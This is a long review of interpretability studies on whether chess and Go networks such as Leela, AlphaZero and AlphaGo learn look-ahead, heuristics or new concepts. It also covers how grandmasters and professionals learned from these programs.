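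The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions were at least three half-moves long. They removed puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules might be enough for those, and puzzles that the main network failed, because it might not represent the correct line at all. This left 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

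In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to Black's king on h8. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then mates by moving from d4 to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move.

For patching, the researchers needed a second board on which the sacrifice no longer worked. They made small random changes to each position and kept the changes that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. In the example, the altered board has a piece on h6 that blocks the rook's check. The researchers then copied the activity for one square in one layer at a time from the altered board into the run on the original.

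In the early layers, patching h6, the only square on which the two boards differed, lowered the odds of the knight move most. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where nothing happens until White's second move. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight lands. The pattern held across the puzzles. Patching the destination of the player's second move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

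Information about h4 must reach g6. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between squares. This network has 360 heads, each with 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. When the researchers patched heads one at a time, a head in layer 12 that they call L12H12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight connected the destination of the player's second move to that of the first, as from h4 to g6. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

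Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. The researchers found 22 whose weights link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Such heads could compute what a rook on h4 would attack before any rook is there. To test this, the researchers took the square where the player's second move would land and blocked the heads for the moving piece from carrying information out of it. They left the link to the piece's current square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. In puzzles with solutions longer than three half-moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

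Finally, they trained a probe to find the player's second move. It gave each square y a score of

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c

where h_y is the activity on square y, h_t is the activity on the square where the first move lands, and the probe learns U, V and c. The prediction was the square with the highest score. After layer 12 it was right in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters. Jenner and colleagues describe this as predicting the best move two turns ahead, counting each player's move as a turn. The 92% is for the square where the piece lands, and only for puzzles that the network solved. A second probe predicted which piece would move there.

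Together these experiments are good evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose the first one. But patching the squares of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect, even though a search has to examine the reply to determine whether a sacrifice works. The reply may usually be too obvious in these puzzles to need much processing. All the effects were also weaker when the reply landed on a different square from the first move.

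### How far the network looks and how many lines it weighs

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer solutions in the same network. The destinations of the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh half-moves) also carried information. Probe accuracy fell with distance. It was low for the seventh half-move, which seems to be near the limit, but still better than on a random network.

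The size of the effects depended on where the pieces landed. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. It mattered less when the opponent's reply went to a different square, and hardly at all when the player then recaptured on the square of the reply. The same order seemed to hold later in a solution, so the network may apply one mechanism at several stages, which would be more general than a separate rule for each position. But a procedure that only followed moves on the board would not be expected to treat a recapture differently. Heads also seem to specialize by outcome, with L12H12 more active when a line ends in mate and another head, L12H17, more active when it doesn't.

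Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two solutions that were about equally good, and to each of which the network gave roughly half its probability. Patching the square of the second move in one solution often made the first move of the other more likely. We would expect this if the network follows both lines and compares them, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Two lines are far fewer than AlphaZero's search examines.

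Even so, Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish "true planning" from "sophisticated pattern matching". A network could learn from many games that a knight sacrifice on g6 is promising when a rook can reach h4, the king is in the corner and nothing blocks the file. A network using this rule would store information on h4 and send it to g6 without working through the moves in order.

### Correct moves that the last layers override

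In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that if the network does look ahead, it often does not play what it finds. They used the logit lens, which sends a middle layer's activity to the network's output while switching off the later layers' contributions. This gives a policy for each layer, as if the network had to stop there and move. They numbered the layers from 0 to 14 and had these policies play one another.

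| Policy taken after | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

In one mate-in-two puzzle, the preferred move changed across the layers from a queen move to a greedy capture, then to a check, then to a quiet rook move and finally to the correct knight sacrifice. Each choice except the last resembles one made by a simple rule of thumb. The table may understate the middle layers, which may contain information that the output stage cannot yet read. Still, it suggests that good moves emerge late rather than through steady improvement.

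But in thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first and the full network played another. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues and keeping only puzzles where the network could find the rest of the solution once given the first move. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. When given the positions after both moves, the network's value output rated the one after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases.

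Some of these successes could be luck. Every layer offers another chance to hit the right move, and a layer that simply ranks checks highly will find many sacrifices without looking ahead. But the forgotten puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. A probe found the landing square of the player's second move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last stage of the last layer. Among cases where patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move led until the last layer, cutting the one weight in L12H12 removed that move from first place in 29.9%, while in the rest something else was enough to keep it there.

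Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. They identified a direction in the activity of layer 13 that made the network favour moves reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity the other way. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push did more than restore answers that the last layer had overridden. It probably made the network more likely to attack in general, which is usually right in a puzzle.

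The last layer's preferences are useful in ordinary play. According to the table, the policy from before the last layer would score only about 3% against the full network.

This complicates the claim that the network's answer is a cached result of search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move the most visits in 99.4% of them. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would almost always have learned from the right answer, but they most likely never did. The wrong answer is therefore not a copy of the search's result, and the right answer in the middle layers was not a memory of that position. The network seems to have worked out a candidate move and then applied a preference that had worked well in other positions, and that preference is at most what remains of many past searches.

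### Rival moves in a stronger network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a larger Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. Miłosz and colleagues say it is the same released version of Chessformer that they trained further. Lin, Jin and colleagues trained simpler components to imitate each part of the network using only a few active features, rather than choosing concepts in advance. Each component had 16,384 features, of which only 30 could be active on a square. Three chess players rated how consistently the features and the network's ordinary units responded to the same kind of thing. Two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, while the ordinary units averaged 2.05.

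Some features detect a single kind of piece. Others respond to squares where the queen could give check beside the opposing king, or where a rook guards its row. In some layers, the imitation leaves up to about 40% of the variation in the network's activity unexplained, so the researchers tested features by changing them in the original network.

The researchers' main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers strongly suppressed three features that carry the bishop's influence to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%. When they instead made the network represent h7 as guarded by a black rook, it fell to 9.3%. Both changes had the effect a chess player would expect.

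The remaining experiment is harder to reconcile with calculation. White's own pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, but removing it raised the mating move's probability to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence, which resembles the older network's preference for safety. A procedure that tried the queen capture and detected checkmate would be unaffected by the g2 pawn. In this position, the move's probability seems to result from many separate considerations, with no final test for checkmate. Such failures are rare, since the network was right in 99.6% of mates in one.

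Lin and colleagues also compared the features that support the two leading moves in a position. Of the 100 most influential features for each move, the two sets shared 7.05% on average, and only 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network seems to assess rival moves in parallel, using mostly different features. Its design makes this more likely, because the output stage scores each move from the activity on its starting and landing squares.

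They also traced a mate in two in which White plays the same moves as in the earlier example, a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook move to h4. Features for the rook's attack were active on h4, and later features carried that information to g6. A different method applied to a different network found the same kind of connection.

### Whether the look-ahead comes from the search

Leela's networks learned from a search that follows future moves, but their training targets are only visit shares and game results. The networks never receive the lines that the search examined, so they can't have copied lookahead from examples. If a network follows lines of its own, it must have developed that ability during training because it helps to predict the search's conclusions.

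Studies of networks that play Sokoban suggest that networks can learn to plan even without this pressure. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies by Bush and colleagues (2025) and by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) that identified planning inside such networks and showed that it affects their moves. Bush and colleagues studied model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards without a search to imitate, so planning can arise simply because it helps a network succeed.

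The comparison has limits. A related study by Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) concerned a recurrent network, which can run the same layers repeatedly and so take more successive steps than Leela's network can. The Sokoban results remove the assumption that Leela's look-ahead must have come from its teacher, but they do not prove that it would have developed without one.

### Stored answers, rules of thumb and look-ahead

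Recall of literally stored answers explains little of what these experiments found. When researchers alter the network's representation of a guarded square or a future rook move, its choice changes in sensible ways, which would be surprising if it were retrieving a finished answer. Recall is most plausible in well-known openings, where none of the patching experiments tested for it.

Many shallow rules of thumb, added together, explain more. They fit the simple preferences of the middle layers, the influence of the irrelevant g2 pawn and the bias towards safe moves. They might account for most ordinary moves, though no one has yet written down a set of rules that reproduces the network's choices. Sandmann and colleagues cite a similar result from Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general procedure.

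Learned look-ahead has the most direct experimental support, but only for a narrow range of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues analysed 2.5% of the puzzles they started with. The network may also look ahead in the easier puzzles they discarded, so this figure does not estimate how often it looks ahead. Even among the selected puzzles, cutting the most important connection had a large effect in only somewhat more than a tenth.

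The larger network's results on forced mates suggest that look-ahead and rules work together. Lin and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.0% for mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. A mate in five takes nine half-moves, two more than the older network's apparent limit. The larger network may look further ahead or recognise a promising attack without following it to the end. If it depended entirely on calculating to the mate, its accuracy should fall much more abruptly once the line became too long.

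Researchers could test whether the network uses general look-ahead or elaborate rules by repeating the patching experiments on unfamiliar positions or, as Cruz proposes, on chess with slightly different rules. If L12H12 still carried the right information on a board with three white queens, it would be less likely to be relying on a rule learned from ordinary attacks.

The choice of positions is a bigger problem. Look-ahead is most useful in tactical puzzles, which have forced lines, but most positions in a game are not like that. Miłosz and colleagues also found that skill at puzzles is a poor guide to skill at chess. McGrath and colleagues used positions from ordinary games, but their probes could not show what the network relied on. None of these studies has measured how much of the network's strength depends on look-ahead. A more direct test would have the network play whole games while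 a program cut the connections from its likely next moves back to the current one, and then measure the loss in rating.

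## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people lack, without having to name them in advance, whereas McGrath and colleagues had looked only for concepts that people already had. Schut and colleagues extracted many candidates, discarded most of them and tried to teach some of the rest to four of the world's best chess players.

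The experiment tests the more interesting form of the new-representations claim, which is that the network's features work in new cases and that human players lack them. The players had to apply what they learned from a few positions to new ones, and as top grandmasters they should already know any established chess idea.

### Concepts as teachable knowledge

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". It counts as knowledge if it helps to solve a task, and as a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who understands the concept of a beak can use it to identify beaks in birds. To make the definition testable, they require that one player or program can teach the concept to another, and that the learner can then apply it to an unseen task.

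A stored answer fails this requirement, because knowing the best move in one position doesn't help in another. But the requirement is not very strict. A player who learns from examples to consider quiet moves before obvious attacks has learned something useful and general, which would qualify as a concept, although we would more naturally call it a habit.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in one layer of the network, which is a list of weights for the numbers in that layer's activity. The higher the weighted total for a position, the more of the concept it contains. Probes use the same kind of formula. The researchers acknowledge that the method misses any concept the network represents in a more complicated way.

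### From two lines of play to a direction

Schut and colleagues start from AlphaZero's search. After searching a position, the program prefers one line of play over others it examined and rejected. They assume there is usually a reason for the preference. The preferred line may increase something desirable, such as the activity of White's pieces, or avoid something undesirable, such as the loss of a piece.

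They passed the positions from both lines through the network and recorded one layer's activity after each move. They then looked for the sparsest direction v that gives the preferred line the higher total at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the layer's activity after t moves of the preferred and the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. Minimising it pushes most weights to zero, so v relies on few of the layer's numbers. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also needs something like a minimum difference between the two totals.)

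Suppose a layer had only three numbers. After one move they are (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one. After the next move they are (1, 6, 5) and (1, 2, 3). The first number is the same on both lines each time, and the third is lower on the preferred line after one move and higher after the next. Only the second is higher on the preferred line both times, so the sparsest direction puts all its weight on that number.

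If the preferred line avoids something, the inequality reverses. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, which rules out some accidental solutions. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the search's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

Layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, and the lines from a single position impose far fewer constraints, so some direction will nearly always separate the lines, whether or not it means anything. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The method's value therefore depends on how they filtered the candidates.

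### Keeping what is teachable and new

The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version should score only about 61% against the weaker one, so the choice of move in these positions depends on things that AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each candidate direction, the researchers then collected prototypes, which are other positions where the search's preferred line also scores higher in that direction at every step. They kept a candidate only if a student network could learn from its prototypes, and this test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was the latest saved copy of AlphaZero's network from earlier in its training that chose the same best move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

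Schut and colleagues judged novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each layer's activity, which is the number of independent directions in which the activity varies.

| Layer | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
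| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games have 412 more independent directions, so at least that many must lie outside anything the human games produced. The researchers therefore searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining direction v from k basic directions of the human games, u_i^h, and from k basic directions of AlphaZero's games, u_i^a. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

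novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ β_i u_i^h‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γ_i u_i^a‖²

They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty filter compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, not what they know. Grandmasters may fully understand an idea but seldom get to use it because their opponents prevent it. Directions connected with that idea would then be rare in their games and look new. The comparison also favours AlphaZero's games because the candidate directions came from them. A fairer check would extract directions from grandmasters' games in the same way and count how many the same filter classified as new.

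### What the student network learned

Schut and colleagues trained the student to match the finished network's policy on some of a concept's prototypes. They then measured how often the two networks preferred the same move on the remaining prototypes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

In the reported results, the student was an early version of AlphaZero's network, taken after 16,000 training steps. It improved faster on new prototypes of a concept when it trained on other prototypes of that concept than when it trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero's network did after a further 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. It cannot have done this by memorizing answers, because the researchers tested it on positions it had not trained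 on.

However, training on the prototypes also improved the student's play in random positions, more than training on random positions did. If each set of prototypes taught one distinct idea, we would expect training on random positions to help more there. The prototypes may be more instructive in general. A student with so little training still has a lot to learn about chess, and could learn much of it from any set of good examples.

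### How much of this the raw network holds

The search chose the lines, so the directions could reflect what the search found rather than what the network had learned. The student test partly answers this objection. The student learned from the finished network's policy, and neither network searched, so whatever the student learned must have been present in the raw network's choice of moves. The student also did better in new positions, which a list of stored answers cannot explain.

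The test is less demanding than it may seem, because the student was an earlier version of its teacher. It had the same design and would have learned to play these positions by itself with more training. Teaching a network of a different design would be a harder and more informative test.

It is also unclear whether the finished network uses the direction v when it chooses a move. The student received only positions that the researchers had selected with v, so the teaching could have worked equally well if v merely picked out similar positions. To find out, researchers could suppress v in the finished network, with the search off, and see whether this lowers the probability of the recommended moves more than suppressing another direction of the same size does. Jenner and colleagues' experiments on Leela included tests of this kind.

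Another problem is that the researchers recorded the activity along lines the search had already followed. A direction may therefore mark what is good about a position once it is on the board, even if the network could not foresee it at the start of the line.

The study also cannot support the new-answers claim, because it used AlphaZero's choice after searching as the correct answer for the human players. At best it can show that the network represents the search's findings in a general form, which would support the new-representations claim.

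Schut and colleagues could not share AlphaZero's code or the games they used because both are proprietary, so outsiders have to try the method on other programs. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted it to Leela. He separated the network's activity into features that the better and worse lines share and features that distinguish them. A simple classifier then used these features to predict which kind of line a position came from. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, was 0.54 for the shared features, 0.57 for the distinguishing ones and 0.58 for both together. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally common.

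This is weak support for the idea that plans leave simple, general traces in the network. Poupart also found that some shared features were so closely tied to certain lines that they worked as "sort of look-up tables". The examples he interpreted concerned piece safety and threats by a rook, both familiar to any club player. He had trouble training the components that extracted the features, though, so the low scores may reflect his tools more than Leela's network.

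*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess positions. Even the unseen prototypes were the kind of position AlphaZero was trained on. A test with Chess960 positions would show whether the concepts also work where familiar openings don't help.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the two rounds of solving and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

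| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published table gives the fourth player's last score as 7 out of 15, but the improvement of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 out of 16.)

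All four grandmasters improved, by 21 percentage points overall. If every puzzle were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 39 points. Five of the 11 additional solutions came from the first grandmaster, who started at zero and so could not have done worse. The other three together went from 13 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be luck.

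Puzzles about the same concept are not really independent, so counting concepts is safer than counting puzzles. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls, so their standard error must be at least 0.32 if it is calculated across concepts in the usual way. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, compared with about seven using the reported standard error. The researchers say the study should be seen only as a proof of concept.

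### Other explanations for the improvement

The study had no control group, so we do not know how much the players would have improved without learning the concepts. The second phase showed them at least 12 cases in which AlphaZero preferred a surprising move. They may have concluded that the obvious move was usually wrong and looked further in the third phase. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think elite players are less susceptible to this effect, since they routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious.

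That answer is not entirely convincing, because the same players missed three quarters of the puzzles in the first phase. A control group could study AlphaZero's solutions to equally surprising puzzles that were unrelated to the concepts in the final test. If that group improved just as much, the concepts would have added nothing. The researchers had a similar control for their student network, which they compared with one trained on random positions, but they had none for the human players.

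Using different puzzles before and after the teaching is a smaller problem. Repeating the puzzles would have tested memory, and allocating them randomly prevents a consistent bias towards easier puzzles in the third phase. But with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one or two unusually hard ones can change a concept's result.

A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. But Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero is trained to play optimally, whereas people may exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. A grandmaster may therefore sensibly prefer a different move that sets difficult problems for a tired opponent.

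Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to predict which moves AlphaZero chooses. Researchers could check this by having an independent engine estimate how much each answer reduces the player's winning chances. If the players' mistakes reduced their chances by less in the third phase, they had learned something about chess. If they agreed with AlphaZero more often but their answers were no better on average, they had mainly learned to predict its choices.

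### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one of the first-phase puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5. If Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, White retreats it to e3. The position is then the one the grandmaster wanted, except that Black has a pawn on h6.

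AlphaZero's line continues with Black castling, then 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4. The knight's move uncovers a bishop's attack on White's queen. White leaves the queen there and captures the knight with a pawn (13.hxg4). Black takes the queen with the bishop (13...Bxd4) and White recaptures (14.Bxd4). White has given up a queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White has no immediate mate and continues to develop. But White is better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. White would be lost without that pawn.

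To solve this puzzle, the grandmaster had to combine two things players have long known how to do, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. The hard part was noticing on move 9 that one small pawn advance would make the sacrifice work on move 13. The line comes from AlphaZero's search, so the raw network may favour 9.Bg5 for some simpler reason, such as a general tendency to provoke pawn moves in front of the king.

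A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later, White offers a pawn by playing b4, even though this weakens the shelter of White's king on b1. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as improving the pieces and exploiting weaknesses for long-term goals, but admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards, too few to show that the player had found the connection.

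### Whether a new combination is a new concept

Schut and colleagues write that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from human principles. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also calculated how their concepts relate to named ones, and found that the concept behind 9.Bg5 was linked to space and recapture. Their definition of superhuman knowledge includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, so such combinations qualify.

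One could object that AlphaZero has the same concepts as people and only weighs them differently. Suppose two players judge the queen sacrifice by adding up material and danger to the king, and both count the lost material as three points. The first player values the attack on the king at two points and rejects the sacrifice. The second gives king safety twice the weight, so he values the attack at four points and accepts. If Black's pawn were still on h7, the attack might be worth only half as much to each player, and the second would reject the sacrifice too. The second player gets both cases right using only concepts that the first also has.

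If we applied this objection to every combination, it would also rule out concepts that chess players already accept, such as the fork. A fork is only an attack by one piece on two others, but beginners who understand attacks still have to learn to look for forks. Knowing when material matters less is also knowledge, and much of a grandmaster's skill consists of it. A combination should count as a new concept if someone who knows all its parts still has to learn it and learning it helps in a range of new positions. The grandmasters knew all the parts of 9.Bg5, but one of them still missed it.

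Schut and colleagues add that any description of a new concept will resemble old ones, because it has to use existing words. That fairly answers anyone who dismisses the concepts because their descriptions sound familiar. But it also means we cannot establish novelty from the descriptions, or from the grandmasters' remarks that some ideas were "something new".

We could tell whether a grandmaster has learned a new concept or new priorities by testing them on puzzles that involve other concepts. Learning a distinct concept should help mainly on puzzles that involve it, while learning to care less about material should help on many kinds of puzzle. Each grandmaster in the study was tested only on the concepts they had studied, so we can't tell from their scores which they learned. The student network's progress in random positions fits a broad change of priorities better, but that network was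 an early copy of AlphaZero with much more left to learn about chess than a world champion, so the same may not be true of grandmasters.

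## New strategies in Go and chess and what human players took from them

Many professionals have studied the programs' play since 2016, not only the four grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught. Records of the professionals' games go back decades, so researchers can compare how they played before and after studying the programs. But this evidence is observational, and it doesn't control for the programs' use of search. The programs were searching during the games that made them famous, so records of those games cannot show whether the network or the search found a new idea. An ordinary search program may also have already found a strategy that surprises people.

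### Move 37

AlphaGo made its best-known move in March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Players usually do this on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, which lets the opponent take a wider strip of territory along the side. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) recounts that professionals considered such a move bad. Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before replying, according to a textbook chapter from Manning.

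AlphaGo's policy network had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. It gave a probability of about one in ten thousand that a professional would play this one. The search then had to overcome that low figure. In programs of this family, each simulation follows the move with the highest total of

Q + U, where U ∝ P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P its policy probability and N its number of visits. Suppose an ordinary move had a probability of 0.3. Its bonus U would start out 3,000 times as large as that of move 37. If the two moves had equal values, the search would divide its visits between them roughly in proportion to their probabilities, and AlphaGo would almost certainly have played the ordinary move. So move 37 must have had a very high average value, as Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*. That value came partly from AlphaGo's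 value network and partly from rollouts, in which a simple, fast policy plays the game to the end.

AlphaGo would not have chosen the move if it had played by its policy network alone, so the episode is better evidence that search can correct a network than that a network can surpass search. Unlike AlphaZero's, this policy network was also not distilled from search. Silver and colleagues explain that the first AlphaGo's policy learned from human games and then from the results of self-play, not from the search's visit counts.

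The value network may have contributed to the choice of move 37. It had learned to predict the winner from games of self-play, so it could have formed a judgement about fifth-line stones that no human had taught it. But the one-in-ten-thousand figure doesn't show how much the value network, the rollouts and the search each contributed. To find out, researchers could use the value network alone to compare the position after move 37 with the position after the ordinary move. If it rated move 37 higher, the network contained the judgement before any search began. Otherwise, AlphaGo found the move's merits through the search or the rollouts.

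Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He was judging the whole program, so his remark doesn't show which part of it was creative.

### Corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found and dropped

AlphaGo Zero is more relevant to distillation because it learned without human games and trained its policy to match its own search. Silver and colleagues tracked its use of joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that professionals regard as fair to both sides. During a three-day training run of 4.9 million games, it discovered five common human joseki. It most often played a weak corner move after 10 hours, a sequence called the 3-3 invasion after 47 hours, and later a variation of that invasion that professionals had not known.

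When Black claims a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from each edge, White can invade diagonally underneath it, three lines from each edge, and take the corner territory. In return, Black gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers used to warn against invading early, because a wall is most useful while the rest of the board is still empty. Strong programs often invade within the first few moves anyway, and professionals have followed them. The invasion was an old human idea, but the programs changed its timing and some of its continuations, which amounts to a lower estimate of the wall's value.

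That estimate looks like a general idea, since it applies wherever a player trades territory for a wall. But the joseki alone do not prove that the network learned it in a general form, because the same corner positions occur in a huge number of self-play games and the network could have stored the answers. Changes in which joseki it prefers are ambiguous too, because a better search result would replace a stored answer just as it would correct a mistaken concept.

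The self-play games also used 1,600 simulations for each move. Since training pulls the policy towards the search's choices, the finished network would probably play AlphaGo Zero's most frequent joseki without searching, but the published counts do not test this. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting experts' moves, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". It also learned to read ladders only late in training, whereas people learn them early. Neither observation shows how AlphaGo Zero's network differs from its search.

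Earlier Go programs had not supplied such ideas. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) puts the ratings of GnuGo, Pachi and Crazy Stone below 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best human players. Professionals would have had no reason to take an early invasion seriously if one of these programs had recommended it. In Go, search became a source of new strategy only once strong networks guided it.

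### Rook pawns and long sacrifices in chess

Chess allows a closer comparison, because chess engines that used search were already far stronger than people when AlphaZero appeared. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described AlphaZero's style in *Game Changer* (2019), based on thousands of its games. Nielsen led the team of analysts for Magnus Carlsen, then world champion. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019), he describes how the book influenced Carlsen.

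AlphaZero often advances the pawn in front of its king's rook far up the board. Suppose Black's king has castled on that side, with a bishop on g7 in front of it. White's pawn advances from h2 to h6, attacks the bishop and drives it into the corner. The pawn then stays on h6 and restricts Black's king for the rest of the game, even if White has no immediate threat. Carlsen used the plan against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in 2019, giving up a pawn on the other side of the board. Nielsen considers Black strategically lost by the 16th move, although Mamedyarov escaped with a draw. In one AlphaZero game, the advance cramped Black's king even after the players had exchanged queens, so the plan isn't limited to direct attacks on the king.

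Nielsen discusses an earlier game between the same players in which he thinks AlphaZero, as Black, would have pushed the pawn to h3. Stockfish, an ordinary engine, at first rated the move badly. After longer analysis it evaluated the position as equal, but it did the same for several other moves, so its search never singled out the plan. A network that proposed the pawn move at once would save time and would also give a preference among moves that the search rated as equal. But we do not know whether that preference is correct, or whether AlphaZero would have made the move.

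AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices are harder to credit to search. In one game against Stockfish, AlphaZero played White in the Anti-Moscow Gambit, a sharp opening in which Black captures a pawn on the sixth move. AlphaZero improved the positions of its pieces one at a time rather than hurrying to win the pawn back. It remained a pawn down until it captured one on the 37th move, 61 half-moves after losing its own, and went on to win.

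No search could have examined the alternatives that far ahead. Even with an effective branching factor of only 2, 61 half-moves give about 2 × 10^18 positions. AlphaZero's search can follow a few lines a long way, but it must usually stop much earlier and rely on the value output. When AlphaZero accepted the loss of the pawn, its network must therefore have rated many positions as good for White although White was still behind in material. Of the examples here, this one most clearly shows the network contributing something that the search could not have calculated during the game. The network might have learned this judgement from a general feature or from many similar games.

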